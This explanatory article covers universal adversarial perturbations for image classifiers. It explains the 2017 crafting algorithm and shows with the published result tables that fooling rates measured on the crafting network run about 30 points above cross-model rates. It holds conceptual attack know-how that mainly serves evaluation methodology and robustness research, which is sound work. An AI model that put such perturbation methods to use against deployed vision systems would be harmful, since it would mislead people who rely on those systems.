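# How testing universal perturbations on the model used to craft them inflates fooling rates

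## What a universal perturbation is and how its fooling rate is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that usually makes an image classifier change its label when added to almost any photograph. An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a deep neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Researchers score these patterns by their fooling rate, the share of test images whose label changes when the pattern is added. The same pattern can score very differently depending on which network and images the tester chooses.

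A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them, one brightness level from 0 to 255 for each of red, green and blue at every pixel. The network uses the list to compute a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Each image can be pictured as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, divide this space into regions that each have one label, and the surface between two regions is a decision boundary. A change that moves an image across a boundary changes its label, whether or not a person could see the difference.

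An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixel values, often tiny, that makes a network mislabel the image. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to compute such perturbations from gradients, which measure how each of the network's scores would shift if each pixel value changed slightly. A perturbation is ordinarily computed for a single image, and the next image needs a new computation. For example, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph of a whale that a network labels "turtle" after a small change computed for that photograph.

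In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single pattern can fool a classifier on most images. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2017 and is usually dated to that year.) The attacker does the heavy computation once, then only has to add the pattern to each new image.

### The definition and the budget

Write *k*(*x*) for the label that the classifier *k* gives to an image *x*, and *v* for the perturbation, which is a list of numbers as long as the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ask *v* to meet two conditions:

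‖*v*‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The first line caps the size of the pattern at ξ, the perturbation budget. The second requires the pattern to change the label of a randomly drawn natural image with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ = 0.2, for example, the label must change for at least four images in five. *CaptionFool* (2026), a paper on attacking image-captioning models, still uses almost the same definition.

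The condition in the second line includes the classifier *k*, so a pattern that is universal across images for a given network may not be universal for others.

The small *p* in the first line stands for the way of measuring size, and two ways are common. The L2 norm squares every entry of *v*, adds up the squares and takes the square root, so it measures the total amount of change. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest entry, so a budget of 10 means that no pixel value may move by more than 10 brightness levels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an L2 budget of 2,000 and an L-infinity budget of 10. The average image has an L2 norm of about 50,000 and an L-infinity norm of about 250, so each budget is about 4% of the image's size. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes the L-infinity budget of 10 as a popular choice. Papers often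 write it as 10/255 because many programs rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1.

Fooling rates measured under the two budgets aren't directly comparable, because the budgets allow perturbations of different sizes. A pattern that moves all 150,528 values by the full 10 levels has an L2 size of about 3,880, nearly twice the L2 budget. An L2 budget of 2,000, spread evenly, allows a change of only about 5 levels per value.

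### How the 2017 algorithm builds a pattern

The algorithm needs a trained network, here called the crafting model, and a set of pictures, the crafting images. It starts from a blank pattern, *v* = 0, and goes through the pictures one at a time:

1. Add the current *v* to the picture and look at the label. If the label already differs from the original one, leave *v* alone and go to the next picture.
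2. If the label has not changed, find the smallest extra push that would change it.
3. Add this push to *v*.
4. If *v* now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern that fits.
5. After each full pass, compute the fooling rate on the crafting images. Stop if it has reached the target, 1 − δ; otherwise start another pass.

Step 2 is where the work lies, and the algorithm hands it to DeepFool. Take the easiest case, a classifier with two labels that decides by the sign of *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. Its boundary is flat, and the shortest way across is straight at it, along the perpendicular:

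*r* = − *f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

A deep network's decision boundaries are curved, so DeepFool treats them as flat near the current point, computes the step to the boundary, takes it, and repeats until the label changes. When there are many labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival label and moves toward the nearest. These steps tend to land on the boundary itself, so *DeepFool* lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross it. Kühne and Tödtli (2020), in *Combining Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a replication of the 2017 work, capped DeepFool at ten steps per image and found that they lacked the computing power to check the boundaries of all 1,000 labels.

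Step 4, the projection, depends on the norm. Under an L-infinity budget of 10, it clips each entry separately. If three entries of *v* are 6, −9 and 4, and the new push adds 7, −3 and 1, the sums are 13, −12 and 5, which the projection clips to 10, −10 and 5. Under an L2 budget of 2,000, it multiplies every entry by the same factor, which is 0.8 for a pattern of size 2,500. Kühne and Tödtli point out that in both cases the trimming can undo a success on an earlier picture. This is one reason the algorithm makes more than one pass. The published results gave a stopping condition but no number of passes, so they stopped after 20, when the rate had more or less settled.

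The resulting pattern also depends on the order of the crafting images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled those images five ways for one network, GoogLeNet, and got five patterns that look similar but are nearly perpendicular as directions in image space, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. Because each run can produce a different pattern, a published fooling rate applies to one pattern from one run.

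The algorithm uses only one network, the crafting model. It uses the model's labels to find the pictures that don't yet fool the model, its gradients to adjust the pattern, and its fooling rate to determine when to stop. Zhang and colleagues describe faster methods that drop DeepFool and adjust the pattern directly by gradient, but these also take their gradients from a particular network.

### Counting label changes

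For *N* test images, the fooling rate is

fooling rate = (1/*N*) × (number of images *x* for which *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*))

Some papers call the fooling rate the "fooling ratio" or "fool ratio". Zhang and colleagues call it the most widely used measure of a universal perturbation. They distinguish it from the *targeted* fooling ratio, which counts only the images that the model gives one label chosen in advance by the attacker.

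Ten invented images are enough to show how the count works.

| Image | True label | Label before | Label after | Changed? | Correct after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tabby cat | tabby cat | brain coral | yes | no |
| 2 | school bus | school bus | school bus | no | yes |
| 3 | teapot | teapot | brain coral | yes | no |
| 4 | beagle | beagle | brain coral | yes | no |
| 5 | banana | banana | banana | no | yes |
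| 6 | violin | violin | brain coral | yes | no |
| 7 | zebra | zebra | macaw | yes | no |
| 8 | canoe | paddle | canoe | yes | yes |
| 9 | lighthouse | church | brain coral | yes | no |
| 10 | French loaf | bagel | brain coral | yes | no |

Eight labels changed, so the fooling rate is 80%. The error rate rose from 30% to 70%, since the network got three images wrong before the perturbation and seven after it. Image 8 explains part of the difference between the two measures. The network had misclassified the canoe as a paddle, and the perturbation corrected the label, but this change still counts toward the fooling rate as a success for the attack. Images 9 and 10 also count as successes, though they only went from one wrong label to another.

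Mislabeling three clean images in ten is realistic for the networks in the early papers. In the *DeepFool* paper, GoogLeNet mislabels 31.3% of clean test images and CaffeNet, an older network, 42.6%. The share of images that went from right to wrong is at least the fooling rate minus the clean error rate. For GoogLeNet, a fooling rate of 80% would mean that at least 48.7% of all images went from right to wrong, which is still a serious failure.

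The fooling rate also doesn't depend on what the new label is. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) criticizes this using a picture that GoogLeNet labels "mixing bowl". Some attacks change the label to "wool" or "viaduct", which look nothing like a bowl, yet these count the same as a near miss would. The rate also doesn't show whether the same new labels keep recurring. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels, which the algorithm found automatically. The repeated "brain coral" in the table imitates this pattern.

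The fooling rate compares a network's predictions for the same images with and without the perturbation, so a tester can compute it on any set of photographs, even without true labels.

### ImageNet and its misnamed test set

The images nearly always come from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that the field uses, which contains photographs from Flickr and other search engines that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images. The organisers released the test images but withheld their labels to prevent cheating in the annual competition.

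In most of machine learning, a validation set is for tuning a model and a test set is for the final score. With ImageNet the validation images usually do the test set's job, because nobody outside the competition can check an answer on the real test images. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives exactly this reason, and sets aside 50,000 of the training images to do the tuning instead. (A fooling rate, needing no true labels, could in principle use the official test images. The field has kept to the validation set all the same.)

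Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images, about ten per category, as crafting images and all 50,000 validation images as evaluation images, on which they measured the fooling rate. Kühne and Tödtli did the same. With 50,000 evaluation images, the standard error from the choice of images is at most about 0.22 percentage points. A gap of several points between two rates on the full validation set is therefore too large to come from the choice of images, although it could still come from random variation between crafting runs.

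### What random noise scores

The right baseline for a perturbation's fooling rate is the fooling rate of random noise of the same size, not zero. Some images lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any disturbance changes their predicted label. Only the excess over this baseline is evidence of a successful attack.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions of Fourier Basis Functions* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) measured this floor on four ImageNet networks, using noise drawn from within the L-infinity budget.

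| Network | Noise at 10/255 | Noise at 20/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| ResNet | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| VGG | 11.5% | 19.7% |

At the usual budget, noise changes roughly one label in ten. This rate varies between networks, and doubling the budget raises it by 71% to 89%, so a rate measured at one budget should not be used as the baseline for an experiment at another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar rate under the L2 budget, with random patterns of size 2,000 fooling CaffeNet on 10% of the validation images. They estimate that random noise would need an L2 size of around 20,000, ten times the budget, to change the label of a typical image.

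Random noise can have the same maximum change per value as an optimised pattern but a smaller L2 size. If Tsuzuku and Sato drew each value uniformly between −10 and 10, their noise had an L2 size of about 2,240, whereas an optimised pattern that changes every value by the full 10 levels reaches 3,880. Noise that changed every value by 10 levels, up or down at random, would be a tougher baseline and would probably fool somewhat more images. The difference matters little for a pattern that fools 80% of images, but quite a lot for one that fools 20% on an unfamiliar network.

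### Four tests under one name

Running the algorithm requires the crafting model's weights, since DeepFool needs the gradients. Security researchers classify attacks by this kind of access. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows the system fully, and researchers study such attackers to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. NIST's gray-box category covers everything in between. For universal perturbations, the main question is whether the attacker can see the weights of the model under attack.

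An attacker who can't see a target network's weights can craft the pattern on a network whose weights are available and hope that it also fools the target. Zhang and colleagues treat this transfer as a black-box attack, and researchers simulate it by crafting the pattern on one network and measuring its fooling rate on another, the evaluation model. A rate measured on the crafting model itself is a self-fooling rate, a term that Kühne and Tödtli use, and a rate measured on a different network is a cross-model fooling rate. The simulation slightly overstates the attacker's success because the networks in these experiments have usually all been trained on the same ImageNet images. NIST would classify an attacker with data like the target's training data as gray-box.

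The tester thus makes two choices, a network and a set of images, and they combine into four tests. Each answers its own question.

| | Crafting images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| **Crafting model** | Did the optimisation reach its target? | How badly can an attacker who has this network's weights fool it on pictures the pattern was not fitted to? |
| **Another model** | Does the pattern carry over to a different network, at least on the pictures it was fitted to? | What can an attacker expect who has never seen the target's weights and does not control which pictures come in? |

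Testing a perturbation on the same images and model used to craft it repeats the algorithm's own stopping check. A high fooling rate is nearly guaranteed there, because the algorithm runs until it reaches one or someone stops it. Testing on new images with the same model is a fair measure of a white-box attack, and most headline figures come from this test. Testing on the original images with a different model is rarely reported alone, but it would help a researcher tell whether the choice of images still matters once the model has changed. Testing on new images with a different model comes closest to an attack on a system whose owner keeps the weights private.

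Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran every test except the one at the bottom left, and their cross-model fooling rates are lower than the self-fooling rates for every network they tried. They call their perturbations "doubly universal", across images and across networks. *CaptionFool* still repeats the phrase in 2026, though the original paper qualifies it with "to some extent". The phrase needs support from the bottom-right test, because even a high self-fooling rate doesn't show that a perturbation works across networks.

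Two tests in the same row use the same network, so comparing them shows the effect of the pictures, while comparing two in the same column shows the effect of the network. The top left and bottom right tests differ in both, and separating the two effects requires at least one of the other two results.

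## How much higher the rate is on the crafting model

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues crafted one perturbation on each of six ImageNet networks, with an L-infinity budget of 10, and measured each perturbation on all six, which gives 36 fooling rates. They measured all the rates on validation images that weren't used in the crafting, so the differences between the rates come from the networks, apart from some chance variation between crafting runs.

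### Reading the 2017 matrix

Each row below is one pattern, named after its crafting model, and each column is an evaluation model. The figures are fooling rates in percent.

| Crafted on ↓ / tested on → | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | **78.3** | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | **77.8** | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
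| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | **93.7** | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | **93.3** | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | **78.9** | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | **84.0** |

The VGG-16 pattern fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images (first row, fifth column), but the GoogLeNet pattern fools VGG-16 on only 39.2% (fifth row, first column). Because the two directions give different rates, anyone reading such a table should first check whether the rows or the columns list the crafting models.

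The bold cells on the diagonal are the self-fooling rates, which average 84.3%. The other 30 cells are cross-model fooling rates and average 52.3%, 32 points lower. Even the lowest self-fooling rate, 77.8%, is higher than the highest cross-model rate, 74.0%. The perturbations still transfer to some degree, since the lowest rate in the table, 39.2%, is more than three times the rate for random noise at this budget.

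The four highest cross-model rates come from pairs of related models. VGG-16 and VGG-19 share a design and differ mainly in their number of layers (16 and 19). VGG-F, despite its name, is closer to CaffeNet, and both are small networks with eight layers. These four rates average 73.1%. The other 26 average 49.1%, so leaving out the related pairs widens the gap to 35 points.

Only 13 of the 30 cross-model fooling rates are above 50%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues support the phrase "doubly universal" with the VGG-19 pattern, which fools every other network on more than 53% of images, but VGG-19 is the second-best of the six crafting models. The GoogLeNet pattern doesn't reach 50% on any network except GoogLeNet, so an attacker who used GoogLeNet for crafting would get much less out of the same algorithm.

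### What a single cell mixes together

Comparing a pattern's fooling rate on the model used to craft it with its rate on another model can misstate the crafting model's advantage, because some networks are easier to fool than others. The pattern crafted on VGG-16, for example, drops about 15 points, from 78.3% on VGG-16 to 63.4% on VGG-F. But VGG-F is easy to fool, so that drop understates the advantage.

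A cell depends on how strong the pattern is in general, how fragile the tested network is in general, and whether the two belong together. A simple additive model gives each of these its own term. For a pattern crafted on network *i* and tested on network *j*,

*r*(*i*, *j*) = *m* + *s*(*i*) + *t*(*j*) + *b* × [*i* = *j*]

Here *m* is the typical cross-model rate, *s*(*i*) is the strength of network *i* as a source of patterns, and *t*(*j*) is the fragility of network *j* as a target. The bracket equals 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so *b* is the increase in the rate from testing on the crafting model. The strengths sum to zero over the six networks, as do the fragilities, so each measures a network relative to the group average.

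The usual way to fit such a model is least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. At the best fit in a complete square table, the errors on the diagonal must add up to zero, because otherwise a small change in *b* would improve the fit. The errors over the whole table must also add up to zero, or a change in *m* would improve it. The errors off the diagonal therefore add up to zero too, so the model exactly reproduces the averages on and off the diagonal.

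Now look at what those averages contain. Each network appears on the diagonal once as a source and once as a target, so the strengths and fragilities cancel and the diagonal average is *m* + *b*. Off the diagonal, each network appears five times as a source and five times as a target. They cancel again, which leaves *m*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*b* = diagonal average − off-diagonal average = 84.3 − 52.3 = 32.0 points

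If the table is complete, with every network used for both crafting and testing, the difference between the two averages therefore already corrects for some networks producing stronger patterns and some being easier to fool. The noise floor also cancels, because the rate at which random noise fools a network doesn't depend on the crafting model. If a paper crafts patterns on two networks and tests them on six, these effects no longer all cancel, and the difference can mislead.

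The strengths and fragilities come from the row and column averages (diagonal included) minus the average of all 36 cells, which is 57.7%.

| Network | Strength as source | Fragility as target |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | −0.1 | +6.9 |
| CaffeNet | −0.5 | +3.7 |
| GoogLeNet | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| VGG-16 | +7.4 | −4.3 |
| VGG-19 | +6.4 | −4.6 |
| ResNet-152 | −4.4 | +0.1 |

For a pattern crafted on GoogLeNet and tested on VGG-16, the model predicts a fooling rate of 52.3 − 8.8 − 4.3 = 39.2%, which matches the measured rate. The model is much less accurate for related networks. For a pattern crafted on VGG-16 and tested on VGG-19, it predicts 55.1%, but the measured rate is 73.1%.

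Adding a term for the four related cells fixes most of this. Compared with testing on an unrelated network, the fit then gives a bonus of about 23 points for testing on a relative and 35 points for testing on the crafting model itself. In this table, an attacker who crafts on a close relative of the target therefore gets roughly two thirds of the bonus from crafting on the target itself. The extra term also cuts the unexplained share of the variation between cells from 22% to 4%. That is a good fit for such a crude model, although the 23-point figure is rough because there are only two related pairs.

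Work on other attacks supports a similar split. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), which studies attacks on trained classifiers and on their training data, attributes successful transfer to the target's own vulnerability, properties of the crafting model, and how well the two models align. The fooling rate is higher on the crafting model because a perturbation partly fits the peculiarities of the network that produced it. *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, derives a corresponding penalty, which is never negative, for attacks on a different model.

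### The gap in later reruns

One table from one laboratory could be a fluke, especially as it contains only one pattern per network. Kühne and Tödtli repeated the experiment in 2020 on all six networks except CaffeNet. They used publicly available weights because the 2017 paper did not specify its weights. Their rates, in percent, are below (they call GoogLeNet "Inception").

| Crafted on ↓ / tested on → | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
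|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | **90** | 56 | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| GoogLeNet | 42 | **82** | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16 | 46 | 60 | **59** | 52 | 38 |
| VGG-19 | 45 | 58 | 51 | **54** | 33 |
| ResNet-152 | 42 | 55 | 31 | 33 | **73** |

Kühne and Tödtli acknowledge that they replicated the individual rates poorly. Their self-fooling rates are 4 to 24 percentage points below the published ones on four networks and 3 points above on GoogLeNet. Their GoogLeNet pattern fools VGG-16 on 16% of images, compared with 39.2% in the original table.

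The gap is about the same in the replication, though. Fooling rates average 71.6% on the crafting model (the diagonal) and 38.9% on other models (the other 20 cells), a difference of about 33 points. The original averages for the same five networks are 82.5% and 52.3%, a difference of about 30 points. The replication's rates are lower by similar amounts, about 11 points on the crafting model and 13 on the others.

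Two more groups reran the 2017 algorithm as a baseline for their own methods. Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, crafted patterns on seven networks, including the newer DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-101, and let the algorithm run until the fooling rate stopped rising. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), which proposes DM-UAP, reports a rerun on five networks, including one small one, AlexNet.

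| Run of the 2017 algorithm | Networks | Self-fooling average | Cross-model average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 6 | 84.3% | 52.3% | 32 |
| Dai and Shu | 7 | 80.7% | 47.4% | 33 |
| Kühne and Tödtli | 5 | 71.6% | 38.9% | 33 |
| The DM-UAP paper | 5 | 69.4% | 39.8% | 30 |

GoogLeNet's self-fooling rate varies a lot across the four runs (78.9%, 87.0%, 82% and 55.0%, in the order of the table), but the gap is surprisingly steady, at between 30 and 33 points. The runs are not fully independent evidence, since they all use GoogLeNet and both large VGG networks, and the gap might well be different for another set of models.

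Stronger algorithms don't necessarily close the gap either. Dai and Shu's method raises the self-fooling average to 87.4% and the cross-model average to 56.8%, which still leaves a gap of 31 points. DM-UAP reaches 95.9% and 64.3%, a gap of 32 points. Both methods make patterns that transfer better than the old ones, but self-fooling rates overestimate cross-model rates by as much as before.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) reports a smaller gap. Its method, PSP-UAP, crafts perturbations from random noise and the developing pattern itself, without photographs. Across five networks, its self-fooling rates average 90.0% and its cross-model rates 70.4%, a gap of about 20 points. The gap therefore depends on the method as well as the networks, so subtracting a standard 32 points from a published self-fooling rate is not a reliable way to estimate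 the cross-model rate.

### Averages that include the crafting network

Many papers reduce a row of such a table to a single average, meant to show how well a pattern works across networks. If the row includes the crafting model, the average contains one self-fooling rate, which has more weight when there are fewer networks. Kühne and Tödtli's experiment on combining networks shows how much this can matter. They score patterns on three networks and state openly that their average includes the original one. The last column here excludes the original network.

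| Crafted on | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | Published average | Without crafting networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 82% | 16% | 16% | 38% | 16% |
| VGG-16 | 60% | 59% | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| ResNet-152 | 55% | 31% | 73% | 53% | 43% |
| GoogLeNet and VGG-16 in turn | 67% | 61% | 41% | 56% | 41% |

By the published average, ResNet-152 is a slightly better source of patterns than VGG-16, at 53% to 52%. Excluding the crafting model, VGG-16 is better, at 49% to 43%. Including the crafting model raises an average over *n* networks by the pattern's gap (its rate on the crafting model minus its mean rate on the others) divided by *n*. ResNet-152's pattern has a gap of 30 points and gains 10, while VGG-16's has a gap of 10 and gains about 3. The published average is therefore inflated more for the pattern whose fooling rate drops more on other networks.

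Even the corrected averages aren't perfectly fair to compare, because they cover different targets. VGG-16's 49% comes from GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, while ResNet-152's 43% comes from GoogLeNet and VGG-16. It is fairer to compare the two patterns on networks that neither was crafted on, and the larger table has three of these. The VGG-16 pattern has the higher rate on all three: 46% to 42% on VGG-F, 60% to 55% on GoogLeNet and 52% to 33% on VGG-19. The VGG-19 comparison favors the VGG-16 pattern, however, because the two networks are closely related.

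The bottom row of the table shows the pattern that Kühne and Tödtli made by alternating between GoogLeNet and VGG-16 from one image to the next. It has the highest published average, 56%, but two of the three rates in that average are from networks it was fitted to. Only the 41% on ResNet-152 tests whether it generalises to a new network. That rate is 3 points higher than the VGG-16 pattern's and 25 points higher than the GoogLeNet pattern's. This is encouraging for combining networks, but Kühne and Tödtli didn't have the compute for repeated runs, so the 3-point lead over the VGG-16 pattern could be luck.

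Averaging over more networks shrinks the distortion but doesn't remove it. *NAG* (2017), which trains a network to generate perturbations, gives the 2017 method a mean fooling rate of 57.66%. That figure averages all 36 cells of the original matrix and is 5.3 points above the cross-model average of 52.3%. The means in Dai and Shu's table also include the crafting model. Their GoogLeNet pattern from the 2017 algorithm has a mean of 30.4%. It fools GoogLeNet on 87.0% of images, the highest self-fooling rate of the seven, and the other six networks on 17% to 23%. Its average over those six is 21.0%, the lowest cross-model average of the seven.

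### Small and reversed gaps

Some published results seem to contradict this, because the pattern fools another network more often than the one used to craft it. In Kühne and Tödtli's table, the VGG-16 pattern fools GoogLeNet on 60% of images and VGG-16 on 59%. The VGG-19 pattern fools GoogLeNet on 58% and VGG-19 on 54%.

In that replication, GoogLeNet was the easiest network to fool with patterns crafted on other networks, which fooled it on 55% to 60% of images. VGG-16 was much harder to fool this way. GoogLeNet's own pattern fooled it on 82% of images, 22 points more than the VGG-16 pattern did. Every network in the table was fooled most often by its own pattern, although on VGG-19 that pattern led VGG-16's by only 2 points.

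Reading along a row holds the pattern fixed but mixes the bonus with the fragility of the targets. Reading down a column holds the target fixed but mixes the bonus with the strength of the sources. With two networks and all four rates, a tester can remove both:

*b* = ½ × [ *r*(*i*, *i*) + *r*(*j*, *j*) − *r*(*i*, *j*) − *r*(*j*, *i*) ]

For VGG-16 and GoogLeNet in the replication, this gives ½ × (59 + 82 − 60 − 16) = 32.5 points, almost exactly the average for the whole table. In the original 2017 matrix, the same calculation gives between 26 and 42 points for every unrelated pair, 21 for VGG-F and CaffeNet, and only 5 for VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design.

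Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, report a small gap that has the same explanation. They trained a network to turn random numbers into universal perturbations and tested the results on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. They measured the error rate on perturbed images rather than the fooling rate, but the two should be fairly close here because the classifiers make errors on only 5% to 9% of clean images.

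| Crafted on ↓ / tested on → | VGG-19 | DenseNet | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | **66.6%** | 55.0% | 61.2% |
| DenseNet | 54.3% | **75.0%** | 64.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 51.4% | 68.1% | **85.1%** |

Hayes and Danezis point out that the VGG-19 pattern loses only 5.4 points when it moves to ResNet-101, from 66.6% to 61.2%. But ResNet-101's own pattern causes 85.1% errors on ResNet-101, 24 points more than the VGG-19 pattern does. The drop looks small because VGG-19 resists every pattern fairly well, including its own, so the starting rate was low. The two-network formula gives a bonus of about 20 points for this pair, and the whole table gives 16. The bonus seems smaller here than on ImageNet, but the table can't show why, because it covers only three networks and uses a different dataset, attack and measure.

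On ImageNet, some patterns crafted without photographs fool another model more often than the model used to craft them. PSP-UAP's ResNet-152 pattern fools VGG-16 on 88.6% of images and ResNet-152 on 85.7%, a modest lead given that these rates varied by more than a point over five runs. The same paper reports a clearer reversal for an older method, TRM-UAP, whose ResNet-152 pattern scores 77.2% on VGG-16 and 67.5% on ResNet-152. VGG-16 is easier to fool in both cases, and patterns crafted on it reach 96.3% with PSP-UAP and 94.3% with TRM-UAP. The two-network formula therefore still gives a positive bonus of about 10 points for PSP-UAP and 12 for TRM-UAP. These bonuses are much smaller than those for unrelated pairs in the 2017 matrix, so these patterns do seem to depend less on the crafting model.

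The most striking transfer comes from GUAP, an attack from Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020). It adds a fixed pattern to every image and also shifts the pixels slightly, using the same displacements each time. Because of the shifting, it isn't a universal perturbation in the sense of one pattern added under a size limit, and its rates aren't directly comparable with those above. When crafted on GoogLeNet, it fools GoogLeNet on 94.4% of images, VGG-16 on 93.8%, VGG-19 on 93.0% and ResNet-152 on 82.2%. The rate on the other three models is on average less than 5 points lower than on GoogLeNet.

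The choice of GoogLeNet matters a great deal, however. The same attack crafted on VGG-19 fools VGG-19 on 97.0% of images and VGG-16 on 90.1%, but ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet on only 32% each. Over all four networks the self-fooling average is 96.6% and the cross-model average 69.7%, so the gap is back to 27 points. (The caption of the 2020 table has the crafting and evaluation models swapped. The running text fits the orientation given here, as does the table in the journal version, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Neural Networks*. A reader who trusted the caption would conclude that VGG-16 was the excellent source and GoogLeNet a poor one.)

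GUAP's GoogLeNet result is good evidence that an attack can transfer to some networks with almost no loss. But the self-fooling rate is already 94%, so it can't rise much further, while cross-model rates can still rise toward it.

A gap can also be small because the attack barely works. The DM-UAP paper reran the 2017 algorithm with 10,000 crafting images and again with 500. With 500, the average self-fooling rate fell from 69.4% to 27.1% and the average cross-model rate from 39.8% to 19.8%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 7. The pattern crafted on GoogLeNet then fooled GoogLeNet on only 15.9% of images, less than the 18.1% for the patterns crafted on AlexNet and ResNet-152. All three rates are within about 10 points of the rate for random noise on GoogLeNet.

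The shortage of images doesn't by itself remove the advantage on the crafting model. With the same number of crafting images, DM-UAP averages 92.3% on the crafting model and 59.4% on other models, again a gap of 33 points. The 2017 algorithm's gap is only 7 points, between 27% and 20%, because the attack was weak and, at least in this rerun, failed to fit its patterns even to their crafting models. GUAP's GoogLeNet pattern also has a small gap, 5 points, but it is a strong attack on both measures, with rates of 94% and 90%.

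## Why a perturbation fits one model, and what counts as a different model

A universal perturbation works best on the model used to craft it because every crafting step follows that model's gradients. Some of the resulting pixel changes would disturb almost any image classifier, while others work only because of that model's particular trained weights. An optimiser using only one model cannot separate the two kinds, so the finished perturbation contains both. On a different model, the first kind still changes labels, but the second does little or even interferes.

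### A linear example

Two linear classifiers can show the effect. Each labels an image by the sign of a score, which the crafting model computes with weights *w* and the other model with weights *u*. Both weight vectors have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6 (1 would mean they point in the same direction, and 0 that they are perpendicular). We consider only images that score positive on both models. We call these scores margins and assume that they are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on each model. An image's label changes on a model when the perturbation lowers its score there by more than its margin.

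Adding a pattern *v* changes every image's score by the same amount, which is why one pattern can work on many images. With an L2 budget of 8, the best pattern for the crafting model points straight against its weights, *v* = −8*w*. The scores then shift by

crafting model: *w*·*v* = −8

other model: *u*·*v* = −8 × 0.6 = −4.8

On the crafting model, the perturbation changes the label of every image with a margin below 8, so the fooling rate is 80%. On the other model, it changes the label only if the margin is below 4.8, so the rate is 48%.

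The same pattern can be written as a shared part plus a specific part:

*v* = −4(*w* + *u*) − 4(*w* − *u*)

| Part of the pattern | Shift on the crafting model | Shift on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, −4(*w* + *u*) | −6.4 | −6.4 |
| Specific, −4(*w* − *u*) | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Total | −8.0 | −4.8 |

The specific part helps the attack on the crafting model and hurts it equally on the other one. An attacker who had both models could put the whole budget into the shared direction, which would shift both scores by about 7.2 and fool both models on 72% of images. The fooling rate would be 8 points lower on the crafting model and 24 points higher on the other. An attacker who has only the crafting model can't do this because they don't know *u*.

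The two models in this example are equally fragile, but real networks can differ in fragility, which also affects fooling rates. If the other model's margins ran only from 0 to 5, the same pattern would fool it on 96% of images, more than the crafting model, even though their weights match no better. A stronger pattern can also hide a mismatch. If the pattern were twice as large, it would fool the crafting model on every image and the other model on 96%. The example also leaves out the effect of random noise, which changes roughly one label in ten in real networks. Here, the pattern would change none of the other model's labels if the two models' weights were perpendicular.

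It also leaves out the images on the negative side of the boundary, which this pattern would push further from it. With an even mix of the two labels, the rates would halve to 40% and 24%. This omission matters less with 1,000 labels, because a pattern can push most images towards a few dominant labels. Finally, a deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so no single cosine describes how well two networks match.

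### Directions that many networks share

The linear explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, and Tsuzuku and Sato summarise it in three claims: modern networks behave much like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations align with the weights, and different networks learn similar functions. Tsuzuku and Sato then looked for the shared directions in convolutional networks, which include all six networks in the 2017 matrix.

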